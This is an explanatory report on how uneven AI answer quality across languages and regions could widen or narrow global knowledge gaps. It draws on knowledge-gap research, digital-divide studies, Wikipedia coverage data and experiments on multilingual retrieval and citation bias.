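# How unequal AI answer quality could reshape global knowledge inequality

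## What answer quality and knowledge inequality mean

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, is a chat program that uses a language model to answer questions in ordinary language. Over a billion people a week now use such programs, according to the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up to assess the technology. The quality of the answers varies with the language of the question, the place it concerns, who seems to be asking and which version of the product they can afford.

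Variation in answer quality could affect knowledge inequality, meaning the differences between populations in what they know and in their ability to find information and contribute to knowledge. If people who already have good schools and libraries also get the best answers, reliance on assistants could widen those differences. It could also narrow them, since a mediocre answer may replace something worse, such as an outdated textbook or a neighbour's guess.

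Official assessments acknowledge this unevenness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that performance "is uneven across languages and cultures", and cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture and 12% of questions about Ethiopian culture. The report draws on research published before December 2025, so those figures describe models older than the ones people use today. In July 2026 the UN panel still called the inputs and outcomes of AI "geographically and linguistically uneven". It added that the evidence on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings, which makes the size of the problem elsewhere hard to judge.

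### How a language model picks up facts

Developers make a language model by training a neural network to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. A token is the unit of text the model reads and writes, either a word or part of one. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of the connections between its units) to make the next prediction slightly better. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months. Developers then refine the model with selected examples and with feedback that rewards good outputs. The model absorbs facts to the extent that they help it predict text, rather than having them entered one by one.

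How well a model learns a fact therefore depends heavily on how often the fact appears in its training text. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) explains that if a fact makes up a proportion p of that text, the expected adjustment it causes to the model's weights is proportional to p. Common facts push the weights steadily in one direction, while a rare fact pushes them weakly and erratically, and later adjustments from more common material often overwrite its effect. The model can also often lower its average error on a rare fact by predicting something generic. The paper gives the example of a person born in eighteenth-century France, whom a model may fluently describe as a peasant because most people there were peasants.

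Regional knowledge (facts tied to a particular country or community, such as its laws, foods, history and institutions) is often rare in this sense, at least for places with little material about them online. Knowledge about small jurisdictions inside rich countries is often rare too. Badhe and colleagues note that models can do well on standardised bar-exam questions and still invent answers about local statutes and lower-court procedure.

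A model can also give a wrong answer about a fact it has stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, collected 4 million responses from 13 models and separated facts that a model had never stored from facts that it had stored but failed to recall. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts in the benchmark. Many of their errors were failures of recall, and letting a model reason before answering recovered a substantial share of these facts. This result is more encouraging for people whose facts appear in the training text than for people whose local facts are barely written down.

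Retrieval is the other remedy. Once training ends the weights stay fixed, so a model on its own can't answer questions about yesterday's news or a document it never processed. With retrieval, the assistant searches the web or a document store before it answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic procedure in detail. Software splits documents into passages and indexes them in advance, a search component finds the passages that best match the question, and the model writes its answer from the question and those passages. In older systems the designer fixed when a search would happen, while in newer, agentic ones the model chooses whether to search, what for and how often. Tang and colleagues warn that models are poor judges of where their own knowledge stops. Even a well-judged search adds little if nobody has written the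 answer down in a form the search can match.

### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little digital text for training models, however many people speak it. In Stanford HAI's *Closing the Digital Divide in AI* (2025), the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo contrasts Swahili, which by his figure has 200 million speakers but too little digitised material, with Welsh, which has far fewer speakers and extensive digital records. Models do well on tasks that resemble their training data and worse as the distance grows, so speakers of Swahili can expect worse answers. The way models split text adds to the trouble. Tokenisers that compress English words into single tokens tend to break words in other languages into long strings of fragments, and a model learns less from the fragments. (Developers also charge by the token, so the same fragmentation can raise the price.)

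Researchers use the label "low-resource" loosely. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (Nigatu et al., 2024) reviewed 150 papers and found definitions variously based on political and economic conditions, the availability of speakers and experts, the availability of data and tools, and the community's say in what gets built. Quechua, with millions of speakers, counts as low-resource in that literature. *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026) found the label applied to 1,073 languages, ranging from a few hundred speakers to over a billion.

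Their alternative is an index that scores 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on the text collections, models, test sets, grammars, dictionaries and translated sentence pairs that exist for each. Of these languages, 73.6% score below 10, but most of those have few speakers, so the share of people affected is much lower. Still, the number of speakers predicts the score poorly, with a correlation of only about 0.46. Basque and Welsh score far higher than their size would predict. Malay scores 24 despite some 250 million attributed speakers, largely because researchers file most of the relevant data under Indonesian.

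Only 210 of the languages appear in any of the nine test sets that Massoud and Ahmadi counted. For the rest, those tests don't measure the quality of an assistant's answers, even when a developer lists the language as supported.

### Answer quality and three kinds of inequality

Answer quality is how accurate, complete, relevant and usable an answer is for the person who asked. Suppose a farmer in Malawi asks how to treat a crop disease and receives a correct recommendation for a product sold only in Europe. The answer is accurate but nearly worthless to the farmer. Unnatural wording can also make an answer less usable. Koyejo describes machine-translated Vietnamese that made sense word by word but used phrasing no Vietnamese speaker would find natural. A benchmark that marks answers right or wrong can miss both problems.

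Knowledge inequality also needs taking apart. Redi, Gerlach and colleagues (2020), in *A Taxonomy of Knowledge Gaps for Wikimedia Projects (Second Draft)*, sort the gaps in Wikipedia and its sister projects into gaps among readers, among contributors and in content. The same division works outside Wikipedia, with slightly different names:

- inequality in what people know;
- inequality in what is on record about them;
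- inequality in who contributes to the record.

Gender on Wikipedia illustrates all of these inequalities at once. In the studies that Redi and colleagues gathered, about 75% of readers were men, fewer than 20% of biographies were about women, and the gender imbalance was greater among editors than among readers. But the inequalities don't always occur together. People in a town might get excellent answers about medicine and tax even though the web has almost nothing about the town and none of them ever contributes to it.

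Gaps in readership, contribution and content also reinforce one another. In a model that the Wikimedia Foundation uses for planning, some readers become contributors, more contributors produce more varied content, and more varied content attracts new readers. Redi and colleagues adopt this model alongside the work of Shaw and Hargittai, who describe the route to contributing as a pipeline. A person has to be online, have heard of Wikipedia, have visited it, know that anyone can edit it, and then edit it. Barriers at each step remove more people from some groups than from others, so a small initial gap can become large by the end.

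### A simple model of who gains

The effect of assistants on what people know comes down, in the simplest case, to a short formula. Suppose all members of a group face the same run of factual questions. Before assistants, they rely on a baseline source: web search, a book, a neighbour or nothing. Four quantities then matter:

- *u*, the share of the group who use an assistant;
- *r*, the share of a user's questions on which they act on its answer;
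- *a*, the chance that the assistant's answer is right;
- *b*, the chance that the baseline source would have been right.

On a fraction *u* × *r* of the group's questions the assistant replaces the baseline source, and on the others nothing changes. The group's share of right answers moves from *b* to (1 − *ur*)*b* + *ura*. Subtract *b* and what remains is the gain:

gain = *u* × *r* × (*a* − *b*)

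An example with invented numbers shows how the gap can narrow even when the poor group has fewer users and they get worse answers. In a rich group, *u* is 0.29, *r* is 0.6, *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.8, so the gain is 0.29 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.0174, or about 1.7 extra right answers per hundred questions. In a poor group, *u* is 0.16, *r* is also 0.6 and *a* is 0.75, but *b* is 0.4 because the old sources were right only 40% of the time. The gain is 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.0336, or about 3.4 extra right answers per hundred.

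If the poor group's *b* is instead 0.7 and everything else stays the same, its gain falls to 0.0048, well under the rich group's, and the gap widens. The assistant is as good as before, but the poor group had less to gain from it. With these numbers, the gap widens once the poor group's *b* exceeds about 0.57.

If *a* falls below *b*, reliance does harm. A district with a good nurse and a well-run radio farming programme might have a *b* of 0.8 on the questions those sources cover, compared with an *a* of 0.75. The poor group would then lose 0.0048. Recruiting more users would increase the loss, to 0.0087 at the rich group's rate of use.

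Much of the public worry is about adoption (*u*). The knowledge gap hypothesis, proposed in 1970, holds that new information reaches better-off groups faster and so widens gaps in knowledge, which makes it natural to ask who adopts AI first. Language benchmarks measure the quality of an assistant's answers (*a*). Adoption and answer quality alone can't show whether a gap will widen or narrow, because that also depends on the quality of the source the assistant replaces (*b*), which tests of the assistant don't measure.

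### Absolute and relative gaps

Whether a gap has narrowed can also depend on the measure. The absolute gap is the difference between two groups' figures, and the relative gap is their ratio. The table uses the invented numbers above and varies only the poor group's baseline. The rich group always moves from 0.800 to 0.817.

| Poor group's *b* | Poor group's gain | Absolute gap, before and after | Ratio of rich to poor, before and after |
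|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.0336 | 0.400 → 0.384 | 2.000 → 1.885 |
| 0.6 | 0.0144 | 0.200 → 0.203 | 1.333 → 1.330 |
| 0.7 | 0.0048 | 0.100 → 0.113 | 1.143 → 1.160 |
| 0.8 | −0.0048 | 0.000 → 0.022 | 1.000 → 1.028 |

At a baseline of 0.6, the difference between the rich and poor groups grows while the ratio shrinks, because the poor group gains fewer right answers but more in proportion to where it started. Both changes are tiny here, but with larger effects, two honest analysts could report opposite findings from the same data.

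Ratios also depend on whether one counts right or wrong answers. At a baseline of 0.4, the ratio of the rich group's right answers to the poor group's falls from 2.00 to 1.89, but the ratio of the poor group's wrong answers to the rich group's rises from 3.00 to 3.10. The absolute gap is the same either way, which is a good reason to look at it first.

### What the model leaves out

The formula gives every question equal weight, so a wrong drug dose counts the same as a wrong film date. A group could therefore gain on average while losing on the few questions that matter most to it. The formula also treats having no answer the same as believing a false one, since neither is right. This overstates the benefit of assistants where *b* is low, because people with nothing to consult may know that they don't know and wait or ask around, but they may act on a fluent wrong answer.

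The model also leaves out depth of understanding. It gives the same score to a person who copies a correct answer and a person who could now work out the next one alone. It also treats *r* and *a* as separate, but people who can spot bad answers will ignore some of them, so the answers they act on will be better than the assistant's average. Users who can't spot bad answers don't have this protection.

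Finally, the model treats *a* and *b* as fixed, but in reality they may change. Both depend on what people have written, through the pages that search engines find and the text that models learn from. If people who once read and edited those pages turn to assistants instead, the pages may deteriorate, and a group could gain this year while the sources behind both numbers get worse.

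## What earlier media did to knowledge gaps

People hoped that newspapers, television and the internet would spread knowledge more evenly. Researchers have tested this since the 1960s, mostly by comparing people with more and less schooling within one country. They found that new media often taught everyone something but left the better educated further ahead.

### The knowledge gap hypothesis

Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970), in *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*, proposed that as the mass media put out more information, people of higher socioeconomic status learn it faster than others, so the knowledge gap tends to grow even though both groups learn. They used education as their measure of status. They meant the claim to apply to public affairs and science news, but not necessarily to subjects with their own followings, such as sport, gardening or share prices.

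They gave five reasons to expect a widening gap. Educated people tend to have better communication skills, so they read and follow the news more easily. They have more prior knowledge, which helps them notice a new story and understand it. They have wider social contacts to discuss it with. They choose to follow more news, and may also accept and remember it selectively. The fifth reason is the medium itself. Most science and public affairs news appeared in print, which higher-status people used more, and newspapers drop a topic once it stops being new, whereas advertisers repeat a message until nearly everyone has absorbed it.

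Social contact, one of these reasons, probably explains little of the gap on its own. The meta-analysis *Does Interpersonal Discussion Increase Political Knowledge?* pooled 134 studies and found a correlation of only 0.15 between how often people discuss politics and how much they know about it.

The original evidence came from four kinds of study. In one study, the difference in awareness between educational groups widened over the two days after the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev lost office in 1964. Opinion polls showed a similar pattern over a longer period. The share of college-educated Americans who believed that people would reach the moon in the foreseeable future rose from under 20% in 1949 to over 80% in 1965. Among those with only a grade-school education, it had reached just 38% by 1965. These polls measured a belief rather than knowledge, and the college-educated group included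 more young people by 1965, so publicity may not explain the whole change.

If news widens the knowledge gap, taking news away should narrow it. A newspaper strike in 1959 made it possible to test this. After a week without newspapers, college-educated residents of the affected town scored 4.51 out of 11 on a current affairs test, and those with a high-school education scored 4.07. In a nearby town that still had its paper, the scores were 5.46 and 4.38. The gap was less than half as large in the strike town, as predicted, but nobody had tested either town before the strike, and the town with a paper was smaller and better off.

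Tichenor and colleagues also ran an experiment in Minneapolis and St Paul, where they asked 600 people to read two science articles each and recall what they said. They expected education to matter more for topics that had already received heavy publicity. In all four comparisons, the correlation between education and understanding was higher for those topics, for example 0.28 against 0.12 for the second social science article each person read. But the samples were small, and none of the four differences is statistically significant on a standard test.

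The early evidence was suggestive and mostly consistent, but Tichenor and colleagues were unsure how widely the hypothesis applied. They thought heavy coverage of the 1969 moon landing had probably closed the knowledge gap about whether people could reach the moon, but they worried that the media usually move on before slower learners catch up. They also suggested that television might be a "knowledge leveler" because its use depended less on education.

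### Whether the gap grows

Research supports a lasting knowledge gap much more firmly than a growing one. Hwang and Jeong (2009) combined 71 effect sizes from 46 studies and found a consistent, moderate correlation between education and knowledge, according to the blog post *Knowledge Gap Research* (2010). By convention, a moderate correlation is around 0.3, which would mean that education accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in what people know. But the correlation didn't grow over time, and it was no higher for topics with more publicity. Both results count against the distinctive part of the knowledge gap hypothesis, which is that the gap grows.

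Ten years later, *What we do and don't know* (Lind and Boomgaarden, 2019) reviewed studies published between 1966 and 2018 and again found that educated people know more in every geographical setting examined, though only on topics that weren't politically contested. Unlike Hwang and Jeong, Lind and Boomgaarden also found support for the claim that more media information widens the gap, but the effect depended on the medium. Television left gaps about the same, while print and especially online media seemed to increase them.

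The later review covers many more years of internet use, which may explain part of the disagreement. The size of the gap also depends on how researchers measure knowledge. In Hwang and Jeong's data, the gap was smaller when researchers counted the arguments a person could list, whatever their quality, than when they asked questions with right and wrong answers. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Knowledge Gap* (2026), which applies the hypothesis to AI, repeats an older complaint that researchers in the field never properly defined knowledge.

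One possible reason online media do worse than television at narrowing knowledge gaps is that they offer more choice. When there were only a handful of broadcast channels, Americans who turned on the television in the early evening often had to watch the news or switch off. Cable and the internet offered entertainment at every hour, so people who didn't like news could avoid it entirely, while those who did could get more of it. *Efficient Choice, Inefficient Democracy?* reports a larger gap between the best and worst informed among people with cable or internet access than among people with neither.

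Evidence from people's browsing records fits this explanation. *Tracing Knowledge Gaps* (2025) combined such records with surveys in Switzerland and Germany early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Less educated participants read less news about the virus, but they learned at least as much as others from the news they did read. Their disadvantage came mostly from what they chose to read. That may not be true of every subject, since a new disease gives everyone a reason to pay attention. Format can also matter once people start reading. In *Knowledge acquisition gaps*, an experiment with 123 South Koreans, Yang and Grabe found that less educated people learned more from a newspaper than from an online news source, while highly educated people did equally well with both.

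### Sesame Street

The best-known attempt to narrow a knowledge gap with television is *Sesame Street*, which American public television first broadcast in November 1969. Its makers wanted to teach letters, numbers and other basics to preschool children, particularly those from poor families. The programme was free, and children could follow it without knowing how to read.

Samuel Ball and Gerry Ann Bogatz of the Educational Testing Service, a non-profit test developer, evaluated the first season. They encouraged some families to watch and planned to compare their children with children from other families. The show was so popular that many of the other children watched too, so they compared heavy and light viewers instead. Children who watched more gained more, whether their families were poor or better off. Frequent viewers from poor families also gained more than better-off children who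 rarely watched.

In *"Sesame Street" Revisited*, Cook and colleagues (1975) reanalysed the data and concluded that the programme was probably widening the national gap, even though it taught poor children something, because children from better-off families watched more. They also found that the benefits of viewing depended partly on how families were treated in the study. Some families had received encouragement and attention from the researchers, and the attention itself may have helped the children. Without that encouragement and attention, the gains from viewing were smaller and covered fewer skills.

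A hypothetical example shows how both things can be true. Suppose watching adds 10 points to any child's test score, and 80% of better-off children watch but only 60% of poor children do. The average rises by 8 points in the better-off group and 6 in the poor group, so the gap grows by 2 points even though no child has lost anything. If poor children instead gain 15 points from watching, because fewer of them have books or a preschool to teach them the same things, their average rises by 9 points and the gap shrinks.

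Later work on schooling suggests that the second case may be closer to what happened. *Early Childhood Education by Television* (2019), by the economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine, compares counties where reception of the show was good with counties where it was poor. Reception varied because many public stations broadcast on ultra-high-frequency channels, which many television sets picked up poorly. Children who were of preschool age when the show began were more likely to be in the right grade for their age in 1980 if they lived where reception was good. The effect was larger for boys, for Black children and in economically disadvantaged areas. Evidence on how far these children eventually went in education, and on their later work, was inconclusive.

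The two readings partly concern different questions. Cook and colleagues looked at which children watched and how they scored on tests soon afterwards. Kearney and Levine looked at how access to the broadcast affected whole local populations, including people who didn't watch. They measured whether children were in the right grade, so a child who would have been in the right grade anyway couldn't improve, and better-off children were more often in that position. *Sesame Street* may have helped poor children keep up at school while better-off children moved further ahead on skills that grade placement doesn't capture.

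### Three levels of the digital divide

Researchers studying the internet first asked who had a connection, then who could use it well, and later who benefited from it. They call these gaps the first, second and third levels of the digital divide.

Internet access was very unequal at first. *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (Watanabe, 2026) reports a median gap of 56.4 percentage points in internet use between people with high and low education across 16 European countries, in years between 2003 and 2010 when at most half the population was online. (The equivalent gap for generative AI in 2025 was 28.6 points, though the improvement looks smaller after allowing for the larger share of educated people today.) Access gaps like this can close because the leading group can't go beyond 100%. Jan van Dijk and Kenneth Hacker argued in 2003 that differences in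 skills and use had no such limit and would probably grow.

The sociologist Eszter Hargittai had already named the skills gap in *Second-Level Digital Divide* (2002). She watched 54 internet users from New Jersey carry out search tasks. All of them had internet access, but they differed widely in whether they could find things and how long it took. Van Dijk and Alexander van Deursen later ran similar tests in the Netherlands, where participants completed about four fifths of basic tasks, such as operating a browser, but only about a quarter of tasks that required using online information to reach a goal. More educated participants did better on both. A study of the 2008–09 American election panel, *Comparing the Effects of New Media and Old Media Use* (2011), also supports shifting attention from who has the internet to what they do with it.

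Third-level research compares the benefits people get from the internet. For *The Third-Level Digital Divide* (2015), Van Deursen and Ellen Helsper surveyed the Dutch population, nearly all of whom were online. They found that people of higher status achieved more through the internet in several areas of life, and that more extensive use did not explain the difference. Access by itself can achieve little, as a randomised trial in rural Peru shows. The One Laptop per Child programme raised the number of computers per student from 0.12 to 1.18 in the schools that received laptops, but Julián Cristia and colleagues found no effect on test scores in mathematics or language.

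### Who is still offline

The first level still matters a lot outside rich countries. ITU (2026), the UN agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet and 2 billion don't. The share online differs far more between rich and poor countries than between men and women or young and old.

| Comparison | Share online, 2026 | Difference |
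|---|---|---|
| High-income and low-income countries | 93% and 32% | 61 points |
| Urban and rural residents | 82% and 63% | 19 points |
| Ages 15–24 and everyone else | 86% and 74% | 12 points |
| Men and women | 79% and 74% | 5 points |

An earlier edition of these statistics, which UN DESA's *Progress and Gaps* summarises, put 96% of the people offline in low- and middle-income countries. (ITU revises past estimates each year, so a change between editions may not be a real trend.)

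At least seven in eight people who are offline live within range of a 3G signal, since coverage reaches about 97% of the world's population and only some 250 million people lack it. Cost is one reason they remain offline. A basic mobile data plan takes 1.2% of average income per head in the median country, but 6.1% in the median least developed country, three times the UN-backed target of 2%. Only 57% of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone of any kind.

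Networks reach 92% of people in Africa, but only 28% use mobile internet on their own device, according to the mobile industry association GSMA (allAfrica, 2026). GSMA attributes the gap to the price of devices, weak digital skills and a shortage of relevant local content. The shortage of content is partly a problem of answer quality, because people have less reason to pay for a connection if they can't use it to learn much about where they live.

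### When a medium narrows a gap

Media did best at narrowing knowledge gaps, or at least not widening them, when they cost little, required little skill and taught something people could finish learning. *Sesame Street* met these conditions fairly well, partly because the alphabet has only 26 letters. The news that astronauts had walked on the moon also met them. Gaps tended to widen when there was always more to learn, or when people had to pay, read well, already know something about the subject, or choose the information over something more entertaining.

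A conversational assistant meets the cost condition only for people who already have a device and an affordable connection. Most people in low-income countries currently don't have both, though some can ask through somebody else.

Assistants take less skill to use than search engines. A person can ask a question in ordinary language and, if the answer is confusing, ask for a simpler one. They may not even need to read if the product handles speech in their language. But it still takes skill to know what to ask and to notice when an answer is wrong. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), an education experiment, found that AI reduced differences linked to grades and prior knowledge but created new ones linked to skill in using AI. Half of the chatbot users surveyed for the Italian study *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) had received no training in AI.

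Whether there is a ceiling depends on the question. Two people who want to know which documents a passport application requires can both end up with the complete list, and the one who started out knowing less gains more. There is no comparable limit to what people can learn about medicine, law or programming, and someone with a good education can keep asking harder questions.

Assistants also remove one obstacle that worried Tichenor and colleagues. A newspaper drops a story when it stops being news, but an assistant will explain the same thing years later, as many times as a person asks. However, an assistant mostly helps people who already have a question in mind, while broadcast television sometimes informed people who were waiting for the next programme. If selection is the main source of knowledge gaps, as the Swiss and German browsing records suggest, the need to ask could matter more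 than ease of use.

Television also had an advantage in narrowing knowledge gaps because every child who watched *Sesame Street* saw the same programme. AI assistants, by contrast, give better answers in some languages and about some places than others, so two populations with equal access, skill and curiosity could still learn different amounts.

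## How gaps in Wikipedia and web search become gaps in AI answers

Much of what an assistant can tell someone about a place depends on what people have published about it, both in the model's training text and in the pages the assistant retrieves. Much of that material comes from Wikipedia and the wider web, which cover rich countries much more fully than poor ones. Researchers had measured this difference well before chatbots became popular.

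### Where Wikipedia is thin

The geographer Mark Graham and three colleagues mapped Wikipedia articles about specific places, such as towns, monuments and battlefields, in 44 languages. Europe and North America accounted for 84% of these articles, according to the New Statesman in 2014. The Oxford Internet Institute reported that Antarctica had 14,959 articles, more than any country in Africa, and that Japan had more than all of the Middle East and North Africa.

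Wikipedia editions in local languages didn't necessarily fill the gap. According to Quartz, Arabic Wikipedia had 433 of these articles about Egypt and 2,428 about Italy. Most articles about the Czech Republic were in Czech, but English dominated across much of Africa and the Middle East, according to the New Statesman article.

Wikipedia's gaps partly reflect where its editors live. *Wikipedia world view 'shaped by editors in the West'* (2015) describes another Oxford study, which found that people in five countries (the UK, the US, France, Germany and Italy) made nearly half of all edits to articles about places. The Netherlands had more editors than all of Africa. Graham also found that three factors explained much of the variation between countries. *Uneven Coverage of Natural Disasters in Wikipedia* (2020) lists them as population, broadband connections and the number of edits from the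 country.

Those counts are more than a decade old, but a recent one shows a similar pattern. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) examines Wikidata, a database of structured facts that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. People from Western Europe and North America appear in it at 5.5 times the rate expected from their share of the world's population, and people from the Global South at 0.27 times, a twentyfold difference per head. Fewer than 10% of the entries have a description in Hindi, Bengali or Swahili. Czech is an exception to the usual link between a language's number of speakers and its coverage. Its speakers are about 0.15% of the world's population but account for over 7% of the entries' statements about which languages people use.

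The imbalance extends to news. In 2015 Wikipedia covered about 78% of terrorist attacks in Western countries and 28% of those elsewhere, according to a comparison that *Uneven Coverage of Natural Disasters in Wikipedia* cites.

Wikipedia's coverage depends on the reader's language as well as the place. *Architecture for a multilingual Wikipedia* (2020) reports that English Wikipedia had more than six million articles, while the smaller half of all editions combined had less than a tenth of that. Article counts can mislead, since the edition in Cebuano, a Philippine language, had 5.3 million articles, but a bot wrote most of them. More than half of the editions had fewer than ten active contributors, which makes it hard to keep pages current. For example, London Breed won San Francisco's mayoral election in June 2018. Of 292 editions, 165 had an article about the city, 86 named a mayor and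 only 24 named Breed.

Smaller Wikipedia editions also cover topics that the English one lacks. Brent Hecht and Darren Gergle showed in 2010 that editions overlap surprisingly little, and *Understanding Editing Behaviors in Multilingual Wikipedia* (2015) likewise describes many topics, especially local places and events, that exist in only one or a few languages. *Information Asymmetry Across Language Varieties* (Pei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites a later comparison of English with eight other languages, in which almost half of the non-English articles had no English counterpart. A model trained only on English Wikipedia would miss the topics covered only in other editions.

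### Search results and the languages of the web

Web search has similar geographic gaps. *Digital hegemonies* (Ballatore, Graham and Sen, 2017) collected Google results for 188 capital cities and traced where the pages came from. Wealthy, well-connected countries had much more locally produced content near the top of the results. Even Lagos, in Africa's most populous country, had relatively little, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary. For 61 countries, more than half of the first-page results came from the United States, according to a passage Dempsey quotes in *Digital Hegemony*.

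Ballatore and colleagues found that the size of a country's publishing industry and its scientific output predicted fairly well how local its search results were. This suggests that part of the problem is a shortage of local pages, which a search engine can't fix by ranking existing pages differently.

Estimates of how much of the web is in each language vary widely. In August 2026 the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* compared the number of people who speak each language with the number of web addresses in it. English had nearly half of the addresses, while languages from low- and middle-income countries had few relative to their number of speakers, even when hundreds of millions of people spoke them. According to an earlier World Bank document, 19% of the world's population speaks English, but 45% of web addresses, 56% of the open datasets on the AI platform Hugging Face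 and nearly 98% of scientific papers are in English.

W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English on 49.5% of websites in August 2026. *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM*, from OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity online, gives English only about 20% of web pages and Chinese 19%. Part of the difference probably comes from multilingual sites, which OBDILCI estimates have five language versions each on average. Counting every version gives English a smaller share than assigning each site to one language.

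OBDILCI also gives separate figures for the million most visited sites:

| Language | Share of all web pages | Share on the million most visited sites |
|---|---|---|
| English | 20.1% | 21.8% |
| Chinese | 19.0% | 2.8% |
| Hindi | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| German | 2.2% | 6.9% |
| Bengali | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Hindi has more pages than German overall but only about a ninth as many on the most visited sites. OBDILCI warns that the ranking of popular sites is biased towards European languages. Still, if developers and search tools favour popular, well-linked pages, the figures for the most visited sites may be closer to what assistants use.

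A shortage of local web pages lowers the quality of web search results as well as AI answers. Someone in Lagos who searches by hand runs into the same shortage, so it does not automatically put people who use assistants further behind.

### How a thin record becomes a wrong answer

Models learn rare facts poorly, so facts can first be lost during training. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found in 2023 that models answer a question more accurately when their training data includes more documents relevant to it. Badhe and colleagues add that a rare fact often takes disproportionately more data to learn than a common one. A region with few pages about it tends to have both fewer facts in the training text and fewer repetitions of each.

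A model can also fail to state a rare fact it has learned. When developers refine a model with human feedback, they may train it to hedge on obscure questions, because a vague answer is less likely to be marked wrong. As the model writes, the software that picks each token usually discards the least likely candidates, which may include a correct but unusual name. Badhe and colleagues also say that models trained mostly on modern web text do worse on historical events that people rarely discuss today, which particularly affects communities whose records were digitised late.

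Pei and colleagues tested six open-weight models on facts that appear in a small Wikipedia edition but not on the matching page of a larger one. They paired Cantonese with Mandarin and Bavarian with German. Cantonese and Bavarian each have more than ten million speakers, but Bavarian Wikipedia has 27,000 pages, compared with about 3 million in German. Annotators wrote 294 questions from Cantonese pages and 178 from Bavarian ones, and the researchers asked the models these questions in Mandarin or German.

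One question was about the Hiatamadl, a folk dance popular in Austria and Bavaria. The introduction to the Bavarian Wikipedia page traces the name to a song, "Koa Hiatamadl mog i net" ("I don't like shepherd girls"), while the introduction to the German page describes the dance without explaining its name. When asked in German where the name came from, the model Qwen2.5-72B made up the explanation that it was Viennese dialect for something like "here we dance".

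The model still answered incorrectly when given the introduction from the German page. It now translated "Hiata" as "hill" and described the dance as that of the hill girls, which suited its Alpine origins. This error was more convincing because it fitted everything on the page. The model named the song only when given the Bavarian text.

The other questions followed much the same pattern. Another language model judged whether each answer was correct, and a check of 50 of its judgements found one mistake. The ranges below run from the worst of the six models to the best.

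| Text supplied with the question | Cantonese facts, asked in Mandarin | Bavarian facts, asked in German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8–20% correct | 12–24% correct |
| Introduction from the larger edition | 10–33% | 12–27% |
| Introduction from the smaller edition | 69–89% | 60–81% |
| Smaller edition's introduction, translated | 71–86% | not tested |

Larger models did only a little better when they had no text to consult. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 got 15% of the Cantonese questions right, compared with 8% for the 8-billion-parameter version. These models are older and weaker than the best current assistants, and none of them could search the web.

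Pei and colleagues didn't include equally obscure facts that appear in both editions, so some of the low scores may reflect obscurity rather than language. They also checked only the matching page in the larger language, and some of the facts may appear elsewhere. Fewer than half of the articles concerned the Cantonese- or Bavarian-speaking regions, and others covered Japanese footballers and the Doppler effect, so a small edition can hold facts that are useful to people far outside its region. Questions about local topics were no harder than the rest.

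### Which pages a model uses

Retrieval could have helped the assistant answer the Hiatamadl question correctly, but only if the assistant had found the Bavarian page, ranked it highly enough to read, and used it in the answer. If each step independently succeeded 70% of the time, all three would succeed only about a third of the time.

Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2024), researchers at Johns Hopkins University, tested document ranking and use separately in *Faux Polyglot*. They made up a festival and a war, so that no model could already know about them, and wrote 170 documents describing them in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic. Some documents contradicted others or took opposite sides. Eight retrieval models then ranked the documents for questions in each language. On average, 68% of the top ten were in the language of the question, compared with about 20% expected if language made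 no difference.

To test how language models use documents in different languages, the researchers gave them two and compared their answers with each. When one document was in the language of the question, 42% of answers drew on that document and 30% on the other. Fewer than 9% combined both. When a question asked for a fact that only one document contained, the models used the foreign-language document almost as often as the one in the question's language. That helps people who know exactly what to ask, but someone who asks for a general account of a war may never learn that there is another side to it.

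When neither document was in the language of the question, models showed a moderate preference for English, using English documents most often (49% of the time) and Arabic ones least (40%). Retrieval didn't always favour English. Several of the models that ranked documents picked Arabic as their second choice, while newer or differently trained versions picked English instead. A developer's choice of retrieval model can therefore change which country's account reaches the user. The language models in the experiment, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, are now old, and Sharma and colleagues didn't test any very low-resource languages.

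*Linguistic Nepotism* (Ki, Carpuat and colleagues, 2025), a later experiment, did include Swahili. The researchers gave six open-weight models an English question, several English documents and a statement supported by one of them. Each model had to cite the supporting document. The researchers then repeated the test with only that document translated into another language, so its content stayed the same.

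Accuracy fell for every model and every language, by an average of about 8 percentage points for Spanish, 9 for French, 18 for Bengali and 24 for Swahili. For Swahili, the model Aya 23 fell from 60% to 22%, while the larger Gemma 3 fell only from 86% to 74%. In a separate test with one relevant document and one irrelevant one, models more often cited the irrelevant document when it was in English and the relevant one wasn't.

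Ki and colleagues call this a language preference, but it could partly be a difficulty in reading Swahili. Their measure can't fully separate the two, although they found no meaningful link between machine translation quality and the size of the effect. Either way, the model is less likely to credit a Swahili publisher's page. When questions were in other languages, models were generally better at citing documents in the question's language, as in the earlier Johns Hopkins experiments.

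### ChatGPT's English searches

In both experiments, the researchers chose the documents that the models could use. A commercial assistant first has to decide what to search for, and in which language. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Often Switches To English In Fan-Out Queries* drew attention to evidence that ChatGPT often searches in English for people who write in other languages. ("Fan-out queries" are the background searches into which an assistant breaks a question.)

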